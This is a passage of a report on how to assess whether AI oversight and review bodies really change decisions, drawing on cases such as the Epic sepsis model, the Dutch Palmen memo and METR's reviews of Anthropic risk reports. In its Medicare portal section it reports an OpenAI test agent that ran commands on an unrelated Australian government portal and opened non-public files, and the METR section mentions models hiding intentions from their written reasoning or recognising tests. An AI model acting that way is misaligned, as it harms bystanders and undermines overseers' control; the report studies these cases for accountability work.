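| Before use | Manages risks, tests the system and completes a conformity assessment | Follows the instructions; public bodies and some others also assess effects on fundamental rights |
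| Known limits | States the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks in the instructions | Makes sure the input data suit the purpose, where it controls them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people with the authority to do so |
| During use | Collects and analyses data on performance | Monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
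| Serious incident | Reports to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Tells the provider immediately, and then the authorities |

A deployer with reason to think a system is dangerous must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, though the Act exempts most free and open-source components.

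A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that plans to retrain a purchased model on its own patients' data should therefore get legal advice first, because it might take on the provider's duties.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to firms that build on those models.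 For most high-risk systems, a buyer still needs to get these rights by contract, and an assessor shouldn't accept "the AI Act covers that" as an answer before the relevant date.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had bypassed the board. Kokotajlo said he had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used the unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

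Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later corrected itself and said Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Microsoft said the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later.

OpenAI's directors also heard about the missed approval by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

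Both companies had agreed to the review, and Microsoft now accepts that the trials came first, but it is less clear why. The staff who ran them may not have known about the board, or may have thought that a small trial wasn't a deployment. Neither company has published the board's rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the board could have stopped Microsoft or only objected. An assessor with access could compare Microsoft's release logs with the board's approvals and check whether the rules say how many users make a trial a deployment. Approval after the fact is poor evidence of influence, since people in India had already used the model.

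### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website unconnected to the company. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The model failed to get the data from one health agency. It then found a way to run commands on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and opened files that were not public.

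The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. They are in Australian time, which is probably why other accounts put the break-in on 18 June.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
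| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 4 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 3 |

The last date comes from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

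News of the incident reached the Prime Minister's office 38 days after OpenAI recorded it. Of those days, 29 passed at OpenAI and nine inside the Australian government. With a 72-hour deadline, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But a deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident, or made anyone at the agency read the email sooner after it arrived. The agency's systems had also missed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An official audit in 2024 had already found the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", as Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed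 to it.

OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting can be reasonable because a hasty warning may be wrong, but this wait didn't produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September described a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the intrusions and its response. Extracts from that statement reproduced by IT-Online list credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to patient records. On the four-point score for findings, the email would probably count as softened, because a reader could take it for an ordinary tip about a software fault.

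Faster notice is possible. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

None of the six contract terms would have protected Services Australia, which was a bystander to OpenAI's training run. Bystanders need a law that requires companies to disclose incidents affecting them, and Australia doesn't have one yet. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

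The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would make reporting mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review behind the announcement was more cautious. Its third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until parliament passes it, an agency breached by an AI agent must rely on the company behind the agent to report the breach voluntarily.

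The inquiry has also recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts could have warned the government in August if they had been able to see the security team's records and been allowed to pass on what they found.

### A hospital that tested its sepsis model

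A customer can sometimes learn more about a purchased system than the supplier has disclosed. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large maker of patient record software, on their hospital's patients. Their study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients for each true case. On a common measure of how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63. Epic's documentation had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

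Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The two sides also defined the onset of sepsis differently, which can change the score a lot. The result is therefore strong evidence about this model in this hospital with these settings, but weaker evidence about a hospital that tunes the model first.

A hospital with such a result can lower the alert threshold to catch more cases, but the model already raised alerts in 18% of stays, and staff might start to ignore them. It can also ask the supplier to retrain the model, restrict it to wards where it works, decline to renew the contract, or switch the model off. Michigan had already switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts, according to a 2021 article by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England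 Journal of Medicine*. That was more than a year before the test was published, so the test can't have prompted it, but the decision shows that the hospital had the power to suspend a supplier's model.

Michigan couldn't switch the model off at other hospitals, so publishing the results was its main way of reaching Epic's other customers. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. The study probably contributed, since the change addressed its central criticism, but Epic had also faced critical press coverage and complaints from other researchers. American hospitals can share such findings partly because federal rules don't let sellers of certified health record software stop customers from discussing safety problems. Buyers of other kinds of AI should check that their contracts don't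 forbid them to publish or share test results.

### The trade secret objection

Suppliers object that detailed documents can give away what they sell by revealing how they collected their data or built their model, and a customer may also buy from a competitor. Information about weaknesses can help attackers. Suppliers also object on practical grounds, since one with 200 customers can't host 200 separate audits.

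These are good reasons to protect source code, training data and the model's internal settings, but not to withhold results. A rival can't build a sepsis model from the fact that this one found 26 of 50 children, but a hospital needs that fact to decide where to use the model. Similarly, the EU AI Act will require providers to tell deployers about accuracy and known risks, while the authorities that see the technical files must keep them confidential.

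A confidential assessor can examine what the supplier won't show its customers and report only the conclusions. Customers can also share one audit, which answers the complaint that there are too many of them to audit the supplier separately. If an audit costs $50,000, 200 separate audits cost $10 million, while one audit shared by 200 customers costs each of them $250. However, the assessor examines the supplier's version of the system, and the hospital may run it with different settings. The arrangement also fails if the supplier can choose the assessor, narrow the questions and suppress a bad report. Customers should therefore approve the scope together, and the contract should let the assessor tell them about any serious fault and about anything the supplier refused to show.

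The other response is to test a model's results without inspecting the model itself. Wong and colleagues needed the model's scores and the patients' records, but not its code, and US regulators have advised banks since 2011 to check purchased models against the banks' own results. A hospital can do this before any patient depends on the model by running it silently, recording its warnings without showing them to staff.

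Suppliers that offer outcome testing as a substitute for disclosure seldom mention its limits. It shows that a model misses children with sepsis but may not show why, and it can't show what the next update will change. It also takes many cases. A hospital that sees 20 children with sepsis a month would need 15 months to collect the 300 that the reviewers' condition requires. Fifteen similar hospitals could collect them in one month if their contracts allow them to pool the results.

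## Testing whether the decision can be reconstructed later

Researchers at Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because the hospital still had the model's scores and the patients' records. Assessing a decision also requires records made at the time. In the fifth test, the assessor checks whether someone who took no part in the decision can use those records to work out what people proposed, knew, disputed and decided.

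### What the record should contain

The examples again use the hypothetical sepsis model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposal and system version | Version 3.2 on every ward from 1 March, with its settings and the proposal as first submitted |
| Evidence available | The test report of 12 January, and the date each person received it |
| Each material finding and its answer | "The model missed 24 of 50 children. The team proposes to exclude children." |
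| Dissent | A note by the paediatrician: "I doubt that wards can exclude children reliably." |
| Decision-maker | The medical director, by name |
| Reasons | "The results justify use on adults but not on children." |
| Conditions | Adults only until a new test on 300 children; a reviewer checks the age filter before launch |
| Later changes | Every update, waiver, new ward and corrected finding, with a date and a name |

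Dissenters should write their own entries, because a colleague summarising an objection can soften it without meaning to. Corrections should leave the old text in place. Anthropic, for example, revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader who saw only the new rating couldn't tell what the company had believed before the revision.

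*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, explains why technical records alone aren't enough. It proposes an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The proposal borrows from industries such as medical devices, whose makers keep a design history file. Auditors would build a similar file for an AI system before launch.

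Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) covers how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose. A log can show that the sepsis model ran on a child's record at 3:12 a.m. Traceability in Kroll's sense also requires records that identify the engineer who allowed the model to run without a date of birth, and whoever accepted that choice.

### How long organisations must keep it

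Current retention duties mostly cover the system and its data. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and the automatic logs for at least six months. These duties have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

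The technical documentation the EU requires covers design, testing and risk management, but a provider could complete it without recording who objected to the launch. The retention periods for documentation and logs also differ widely, so if a harm comes to light after nine months, the provider may still have the design documents but have lawfully deleted the log of what the system did.

An organisation should keep decision records and logs for as long as a harm might take to surface, and stop automatic deletion when a complaint or investigation begins. American courts expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

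### Reasons written before and after the outcome

Suppose 80% of decision-makers who weighed the results for children would note at the time that they had, and 5% of those who hadn't weighed them would write the same note. If a decision-maker was equally likely to have weighed the results or not, finding such a note raises the probability that they did from 50% to 94%.

After a child has died, the same claim to have weighed the results is much weaker evidence. If 95% of people who weighed the results would make the claim, but so would 60% of those who didn't, it raises the probability that someone weighed them only from 50% to 61%. The figures are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on many people lying, because people who know how a decision turned out remember their own reasoning differently.

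A date typed at the top of a page is weak evidence of when someone wrote it. Version history, a ticket log, or an email that reached someone outside the team is better evidence. The assessor then looks for the first draft that contains each reason for the decision. If a reason first appears after an accident or a journalist's question, the assessor should count it as a later explanation, even though it may be true.

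Notes written at the time can also be self-serving, because someone who expects trouble may write with an investigator in mind. Early drafts and casual messages are useful because people usually write them with less thought for later readers.

### A reconstruction exercise

1. The assessor picks a case from the random sample, asks for its file and copies it the same day. Anything that staff add afterwards goes into a separate folder.
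2. An outsider who understands such systems but knows nothing about the case gets the copy and four hours to read it. The outsider can't call anyone.
3. The outsider writes down what people proposed, knew, disputed and decided, and cites a document for each statement. "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer.
4. Meanwhile, a colleague puts the same questions to the proposer, the decision-maker and at least one reviewer, separately. None of them sees the outsider's account.
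5. The assessor compares the accounts, scores each item, and asks the participants to find whatever is missing.

An item scores two points if the outsider got it right from a document made at the time, and one if the answer was incomplete or came only from a later document. It scores zero if the outsider got it wrong or couldn't tell. The sheet below is for an imaginary sepsis file.

| Item | Outsider's account | Participants' accounts | Score | What the gap suggests |
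|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and version | Version 3.2, every ward | Reviewers had tested version 3.1 | 1 | The findings may concern a different system |
| Evidence | Test report of 12 January | The same | 2 | – |
| Findings and answers | 24 of 50 children missed; no answer | The team answered by phone | 1 | Nobody can check whether the answer was good |
| Dissent | None | The paediatrician objected | 0 | Staff don't record objections, or someone removed this one |
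| Decision-maker | The committee | The medical director had decided a week earlier | 0 | The committee's review may have been ceremonial |
| Reasons | A note from three weeks after launch | Three people give three reasons | 1 | Nobody settled on a reason, or the note rationalises the decision |
| Conditions | Adults only | The same | 2 | – |
| Later changes | None | An update switched off the age filter in June | 0 | Staff stopped keeping the record at approval |

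This file scores seven out of 16, but the three zeros are more informative than the total, and the assessor should next find out why each gap exists. If someone finds the paediatrician's objection in an inbox within ten minutes, the organisation has a filing problem. If the objection exists only in her memory, the assessor can't confirm that anyone had to answer it. Where the file and the participants' accounts contradict each other, the assessor should check a third source, such as calendars or system logs.

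It is worth having two outsiders independently reconstruct the decision in each of a few files. If their accounts of a file differ, that file is ambiguous, even if both felt sure.

The time limit matters because investigators with enough time and power can reconstruct much of a decision even from a bad file. The accountancy firm PwC needed almost seven months, 38 interviews and the digital data of 53 people to trace one Dutch memo.

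### The Palmen memo

In March 2017 the Dutch benefits agency, part of the tax authority, lost an appeal in the country's highest administrative court against a parent whose childcare benefit it had stopped. The case was one of a group known as CAF 11, in which the agency had cut off about 232 families. Two days after the ruling, the agency's legal coordinator, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo concluding that the agency had acted culpably and advising it to compensate the parents. The agency kept litigating for years instead.

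The dates come from PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021).

| Date | What happened to the memo |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2017 | Palmen sends it to a manager; another manager asks for one sentence to be changed |
| 14 March 2017 | The management team discusses it at an away day, but nobody sends it to the team's secretary for filing |
| 17 and 23 March 2017 | A working group considers compensation and keeps no minutes |
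| Autumn 2018 | Auditors search shared drives by file and folder name and don't find it |
| 4–5 June 2019 | It resurfaces, and an employee asks a colleague not to save it in the document system |
| 7–14 June 2019 | Staff drop a factsheet that mentions it from the final set, but archive the draft |
| March 2020 | Government auditors learn of it two days before their report comes out, and leave it out |
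| August 2020 | Palmen sends it to the official collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry, who doesn't pass it on |
| October 2020 | Members of parliament find the reference in the archived draft and ask for the memo |

The memo had no date, addressee, author's name or signature, so someone who found it might not have recognised what it was. The altered sentence shows why dissent should stay in the dissenter's words. Palmen, the agency's legal coordinator, had written that she wasn't involved in the decision to appeal and would have advised against it. In the altered version, a different choice "could/should" have been made, so a reader would not learn that the agency had left her out of the decision.

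It is still unclear why the agency rejected her advice. Interviewees told PwC that the working group had opposed a settlement without a right of appeal because it would disadvantage the parents. The agency also insisted that parents produce evidence before it paid compensation. But the group never wrote down its exact reasons. The state secretary for finance confirmed this to two members of parliament, who examined the affair in Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022).

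Later accounts don't establish who knew. In an October 2020 email, a former member of the management team wrote that the then director-general and state secretary had agreed to the follow-up. None of PwC's interviewees confirmed this, and the email's author refused to take part in the investigation. According to official answers published by the Tweede Kamer, nobody took minutes at the June 2019 crisis meetings, and lists of action points more or less served as the record. Such lists seldom include the reasons for the agreed actions.

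The two members of parliament listed seven occasions when the memo should have surfaced but didn't. They thought it extraordinarily unlikely that people had overlooked it every time, and blamed the tax authority's attitude to openness. PwC's account gives narrower explanations. For example, the official collecting documents for the inquiry left the memo out, believing it hadn't reached a senior enough level. The official didn't recheck this, assuming the memo would have surfaced earlier if it had reached that level, and didn't consider its contents.

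The seven failures don't by themselves prove concealment, because they weren't independent. One filing mistake can defeat several searches, and the official in August 2020 relied on the memo not having surfaced before. But poor filing can't explain the two cases in 2020 when people had the memo and left it out. The request not to save the memo is also ambiguous. The employee who made it said it was meant to keep the reconstruction of the memo's path clean, but saving a dated copy in a restricted folder would have done that without raising suspicion.

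An investigator can avoid some of these failures by searching the contents of documents as well as their names, and by asking every witness which document they would show an investigator unprompted. Keeping drafts can also help, since the archived draft eventually revealed the memo.

In a later letter, the state secretary agreed that much misery could have been avoided if the agency had done more in March 2017 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). The ministry's new standard requires it to be able to show what documented information a decision was based on, why it departed from advice, and how it handled warnings. The two members of parliament welcomed these plans but thought they weren't yet fully worked out.

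### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR has publicly reviewed several of them. Its first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR then published two reviews concerning Claude Opus 4.6, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

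| Review | Main dispute | What Anthropic withheld from the public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Whether a model could hide bad intentions by not writing them in its reasoning | Small passages, mainly on training and differences between models | METR's issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Whether tests of the model's behaviour still work if it recognises them as tests | Five passages | METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report |
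| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Whether a survey of 16 employees supported the conclusion | No marked passages, but much unpublished evidence | METR removed one significant and one minor issue, expecting corrections |

METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. In the May review, however, it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and reached the same conclusion only by adding other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

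The survey shows how much a summary can leave out. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's March review accepted that all five had changed their answers. Anthropic later disclosed, in correspondence for the May review, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also noted that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would all have chosen it.

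In 2025, outside questions led Anthropic to correct another statement. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's original answers, so readers depend on METR's description of them.

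METR published two versions of both 2026 reviews, one covering the report as METR first received it and one allowing for revisions. In the later version of the May review, METR has no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, although an appendix explains the miscounted answer. Someone who read only that version's summary could miss the error, and METR (2026) recommends the original version.

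METR judged the five redactions in March reasonable on balance, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information withheld in one of them with little downside. Anthropic also checked METR's own text before publication. METR reworded one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models, and left nothing out of the other two reviews as a result of the checks.

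Anthropic could have vetoed either 2026 review. Such a veto would normally make a favourable review hard to trust, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. But METR was free to say throughout that it was working on a review, so a missing one would have been conspicuous. Anthropic gave up the veto in the later agreement on embedded evaluators.

Anyone can now trace these disagreements, but most of the recorded changes are corrections to Anthropic's arguments. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its March review, so the reviews are not evidence that outside criticism affected the decision to release it.

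### Confidentiality and legal privilege

People speak more freely when they don't expect their words to reach their employer or a newspaper. PwC withheld its interview notes from the ministry for this reason, and almost everyone it approached cooperated. Some records would also help attackers, such as a list of actions that a company's monitoring doesn't catch. Clients need to be able to ask a lawyer whether a plan is legal without creating evidence against themselves, so courts protect these conversations under legal privilege.

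Each of these protections also removes evidence. PwC later had to explain to parliament why its report didn't mention that an interviewee had used the word "laakbaar" (culpable), the central judgment in Palmen's memo. Because the notes were confidential, outsiders couldn't check for other omissions. Privilege is also easy to overuse. In American law it covers communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into a test report doesn't make the test results privileged. Doing so can still delay access to the results for months while the parties argue.

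OpenAI has been in a dispute of this kind with authors who are suing it for copyright infringement and wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI first attributed the deletion to "non-use" and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over messages with its in-house lawyers about the deletion, but OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal. Whoever is right about privilege, there would have been much less to argue about if OpenAI had recorded its reason in a dated note in an ordinary file.

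An organisation can protect legal advice by keeping it in a restricted annex. The main file contains the findings, the dissent and the decision-maker's reasons. It should also list the date, author, recipients and general subject of the legal advice, so that an assessor knows the advice exists and can ask a court or regulator to see it.

For other sensitive material, the organisation can mark each redaction where it occurs, give the reason, and let an independent reader compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR asks whether the stated reason is right, whether the redaction balances the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any disagreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.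 This check covers only marked redactions. In its March review, for example, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included other information that the company had shared only in private.

Someone outside management should also be able to call in such a reader. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

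Different readers can also get access at different times. The Dutch government gave parliament a redacted copy of Palmen's memo on 20 October 2020, gave the inquiry the full text eight days later, and sent parliament a nearly complete copy in December. An organisation could plan such stages in advance, giving the regulator access first and the public access after the security risk has passed.

An organisation can prove that nobody has rewritten a confidential file since the decision by computing a cryptographic hash of it that day and giving the hash to an outsider. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file, but it doesn't reveal the contents. It can't show that the original file was complete or accurate, so everyone who objected should be able to check their own entry before the organisation computes the hash.

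## Combining the five tests into a verdict

The five tests give separate results, but a board mostly wants to know whether it can rely on the review. This section uses an invented hospital group and invented figures to show how an assessor gets from those results to a verdict.

### Fifty findings at a hospital group

The group received 40 proposals for AI systems in a year. A committee reviewed them, and the medical director then approved 38 and refused two. An assessor draws 20 of the 40 at random. The sample includes neither refusal, so the assessor reads those two separately.

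The assessor identifies 50 material findings in test reports, fault tickets and complaints about the 20 systems. An independent reader who doesn't know what the director decided judges that each warranted a change. Two clinicians pick out eight as serious, meaning the fault could kill or badly injure a patient. The assessor then follows all 50 through the first four tests.

| Stage | Findings remaining | Share kept | Serious findings remaining |
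|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted a change | 50 | – | 8 |
| Reached the director | 40 | 80% | 7 |
| Got a reasoned answer | 28 | 70% | 6 |
| Changed the approved terms | 14 | 50% | 3 |
| Change still in force at the supplier six months later | 7 | 50% | 1 |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14, so 14% of the findings led to a change that lasted. In the fifth test, an outsider could reconstruct 12 of the 20 decisions.

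### How precise the 14% is

If the 50 findings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 26%. But they come from only 20 systems. Findings about the same system share a proposer and deadline, and often come up in the same meeting. If the director is short of time that day, they may all go unanswered.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients who share a clinic. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

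DE = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of findings per system (2.5), and *ρ* measures how alike findings about the same system are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than findings about different systems, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Dividing 50 by the design effect gives the number of independent findings that would be equally informative.

| *ρ* | Equivalent number of independent findings | 95% interval for the overall rate |
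|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7% to 26% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 6% to 31% |
| 1 | 20 | 5% to 35% |

*ρ* is usually small among patients in general practice. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median of 0.01 across 17 trials and cites earlier estimates of up to 0.28. *ρ* is probably much larger for findings that one director handles in one meeting. The interval widens further if a few systems account for most of the findings.

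The interval would be narrower if it covered only this year's 40 proposals, because the assessor read half of them. But a board that wants to know how the review is likely to work next year should use the wider interval.

Poor records add uncertainty that the interval doesn't cover. Suppose three of the seven lasting changes belong to decisions that the outsider couldn't reconstruct. The assessor can test the systems to confirm that the changes are there, but has only people's word that the review prompted them. If the assessor counts only changes that documents attribute to the review, the figure drops from seven of 50, or 14%, to four of 50, or 8%. The assessor should report both figures.

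### What repairing one stage would achieve

Suppose the group could repair one stage completely while the other stages kept their rates.

| Stage raised to 100% | New overall rate |
|---|---|
| Findings reach the director | 17.5% |
| Findings get a reasoned answer | 20% |
| Answered findings change the terms | 28% |
| Changes stay in force | 28% |

Raising a stage to 100% divides the overall rate by that stage's old rate, so the stages with the lowest rates offer the largest gains. Raising both of the last two stages to 100% would bring the overall rate to 56%. It may be easiest to start with persistence, because retesting a safeguard after each update takes less effort than changing how a director makes decisions.

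The 17.5% in the table assumes that the ten findings staff left out of the decision papers would lead to lasting changes at the same rate as the other 40, which may not be true. The director will probably act on few of them if staff left them out because they were hard to act on, but may act on most if staff left them out because they would have forced a delay. Perfect reporting could therefore leave the overall rate at 14%, if all ten fail at a later stage, or raise it to 34%, if all ten lead to lasting changes.

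A repair at one stage can also affect another. A director who receives 50 findings instead of 40 in the same meeting has a fifth less time for each. But staff who see that findings lead to changes may report more of them.

Health researchers use a similar calculation for HIV, counting how many people are diagnosed, enter care, take medication and have the virus suppressed. *Cohort profile* cites an estimate that only about 19% of people with HIV in the United States had completed every step, although later figures were better. But Kay, Batey and Mugavero (2016) point out in *The HIV treatment cascade and care continuum* that people often skip steps, leave care for a time or return to an earlier step.

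A finding can also lead to a fix without going through every step. A nurse may phone the supplier, who then fixes a fault that never reached the director. The assessor should therefore check the running systems for all 50 faults, not only the 14 that changed the terms. If five of the others were fixed this way, patients are safer, but the assessor shouldn't credit the review.

### Average score, weakest stage or severity

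The average of the four stage rates is 62.5%. A second hospital with rates of 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% would have the same average, even though none of its findings led to a lasting change. A group can also raise its average by improving whatever is easiest. If the first group tidied its files until an outsider could reconstruct all 20 decisions, its average over five tests would rise from 62% to 70%, but patients would be no safer.

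Scoring by the weakest stage avoids this problem, since the second hospital would get zero. The Federal Reserve used this kind of rule for large US bank holding companies. It rates them on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and a firm with even one deficient rating did not count as "well managed". Firms without that status face limits on some activities and acquisitions.

In the staff memo *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues (2025) reported that 17 of 36 firms failed under this rule. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to change it so that a single rating in the milder of the two deficient grades no longer fails a firm, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The staff expected the change to reduce the number of failing firms by seven. They argued that the new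 rule better reflects a firm's overall condition, but accepted that firms may have less incentive to fix a single deficiency. Some critics said the new rule would have given a well-managed rating to some banks that later collapsed.

Such forgiveness is harder to justify when assessing a review. A bank with plenty of capital may survive a period of poor governance, but a good committee debate can't help with a finding that nobody passed on. The first four tests form a chain, so strength in one can't make up for a complete failure in another. Reconstruction is different because a badly recorded decision can still be a good one. Its result should affect the assessor's confidence in the verdict, not how much influence the verdict credits to the review.

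However, judging an organisation only by its weakest stage leaves out losses at the other stages. Two organisations can both have a weakest stage of 50%, but one with rates of 100% at the other three stages keeps half of its findings, while one with 50% at all four keeps only 6%.

Neither method shows which findings failed to produce lasting change. Of the hospital group's eight serious findings, one never reached the director and one got no reasoned answer. Three got an answer but no change, and two led to safeguards that had lapsed within six months. Only one finding led to a change that is still in force. Eight findings are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, since it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 47%. But the assessor can identify the seven faults that remain and find out who could fix them.

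Considering severity could also make the verdict more favourable. If the seven lasting changes had fixed seven of the eight serious findings, the overall rate would still be 14%, but the group would have fixed most of the problems that could kill someone.

An assessor should therefore examine the serious findings one by one, then calculate the overall rate. The stage rates help the assessor decide what to repair. Even research ethics committees, which are much older than AI review boards, have no accepted pass mark. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 studies of ethics review, and was written when there was no established consensus on how to evaluate it. A board has to choose its own threshold, and should do so before it sees the results.

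### A verdict on the hospital group

The hospital group's review has real influence. Fourteen findings changed what the director approved, and the dates and the reasons recorded at the time support this for most of them. One of the two refusals is further evidence. The proposal had funding and a keen sponsor, and the director refused it the day after a security reviewer showed that outsiders could open patients' files. The other refusal shows nothing about influence, because that proposal's supplier had already gone bankrupt.

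But the board shouldn't rely on this review to protect patients. Seven of the eight serious faults remain in systems staff are using, and half of the changes the director approved disappeared within six months. The assessor should report these faults to the director as soon as they are confirmed, without waiting for the final report.

Someone could overturn the finding that the review has influence only by showing that all 14 changes and the second refusal had other causes. For example, purchase orders from before the review might already contain the changed terms, and emails might show that the sponsor had lost interest. If only the refusal had another cause, the assessor should conclude that reviewers can influence the terms of approval but may be unable to stop a launch.

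The criticism of the group's patient protection could also be wrong. A second independent reader might conclude that the director had good reasons for changing nothing after three of the serious findings. If the supplier had also replaced the two lapsed safeguards with better ones, two serious faults would remain instead of seven. Early drafts might show that teams had fixed many other serious faults before submitting their proposals.

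### Missing influence that came early

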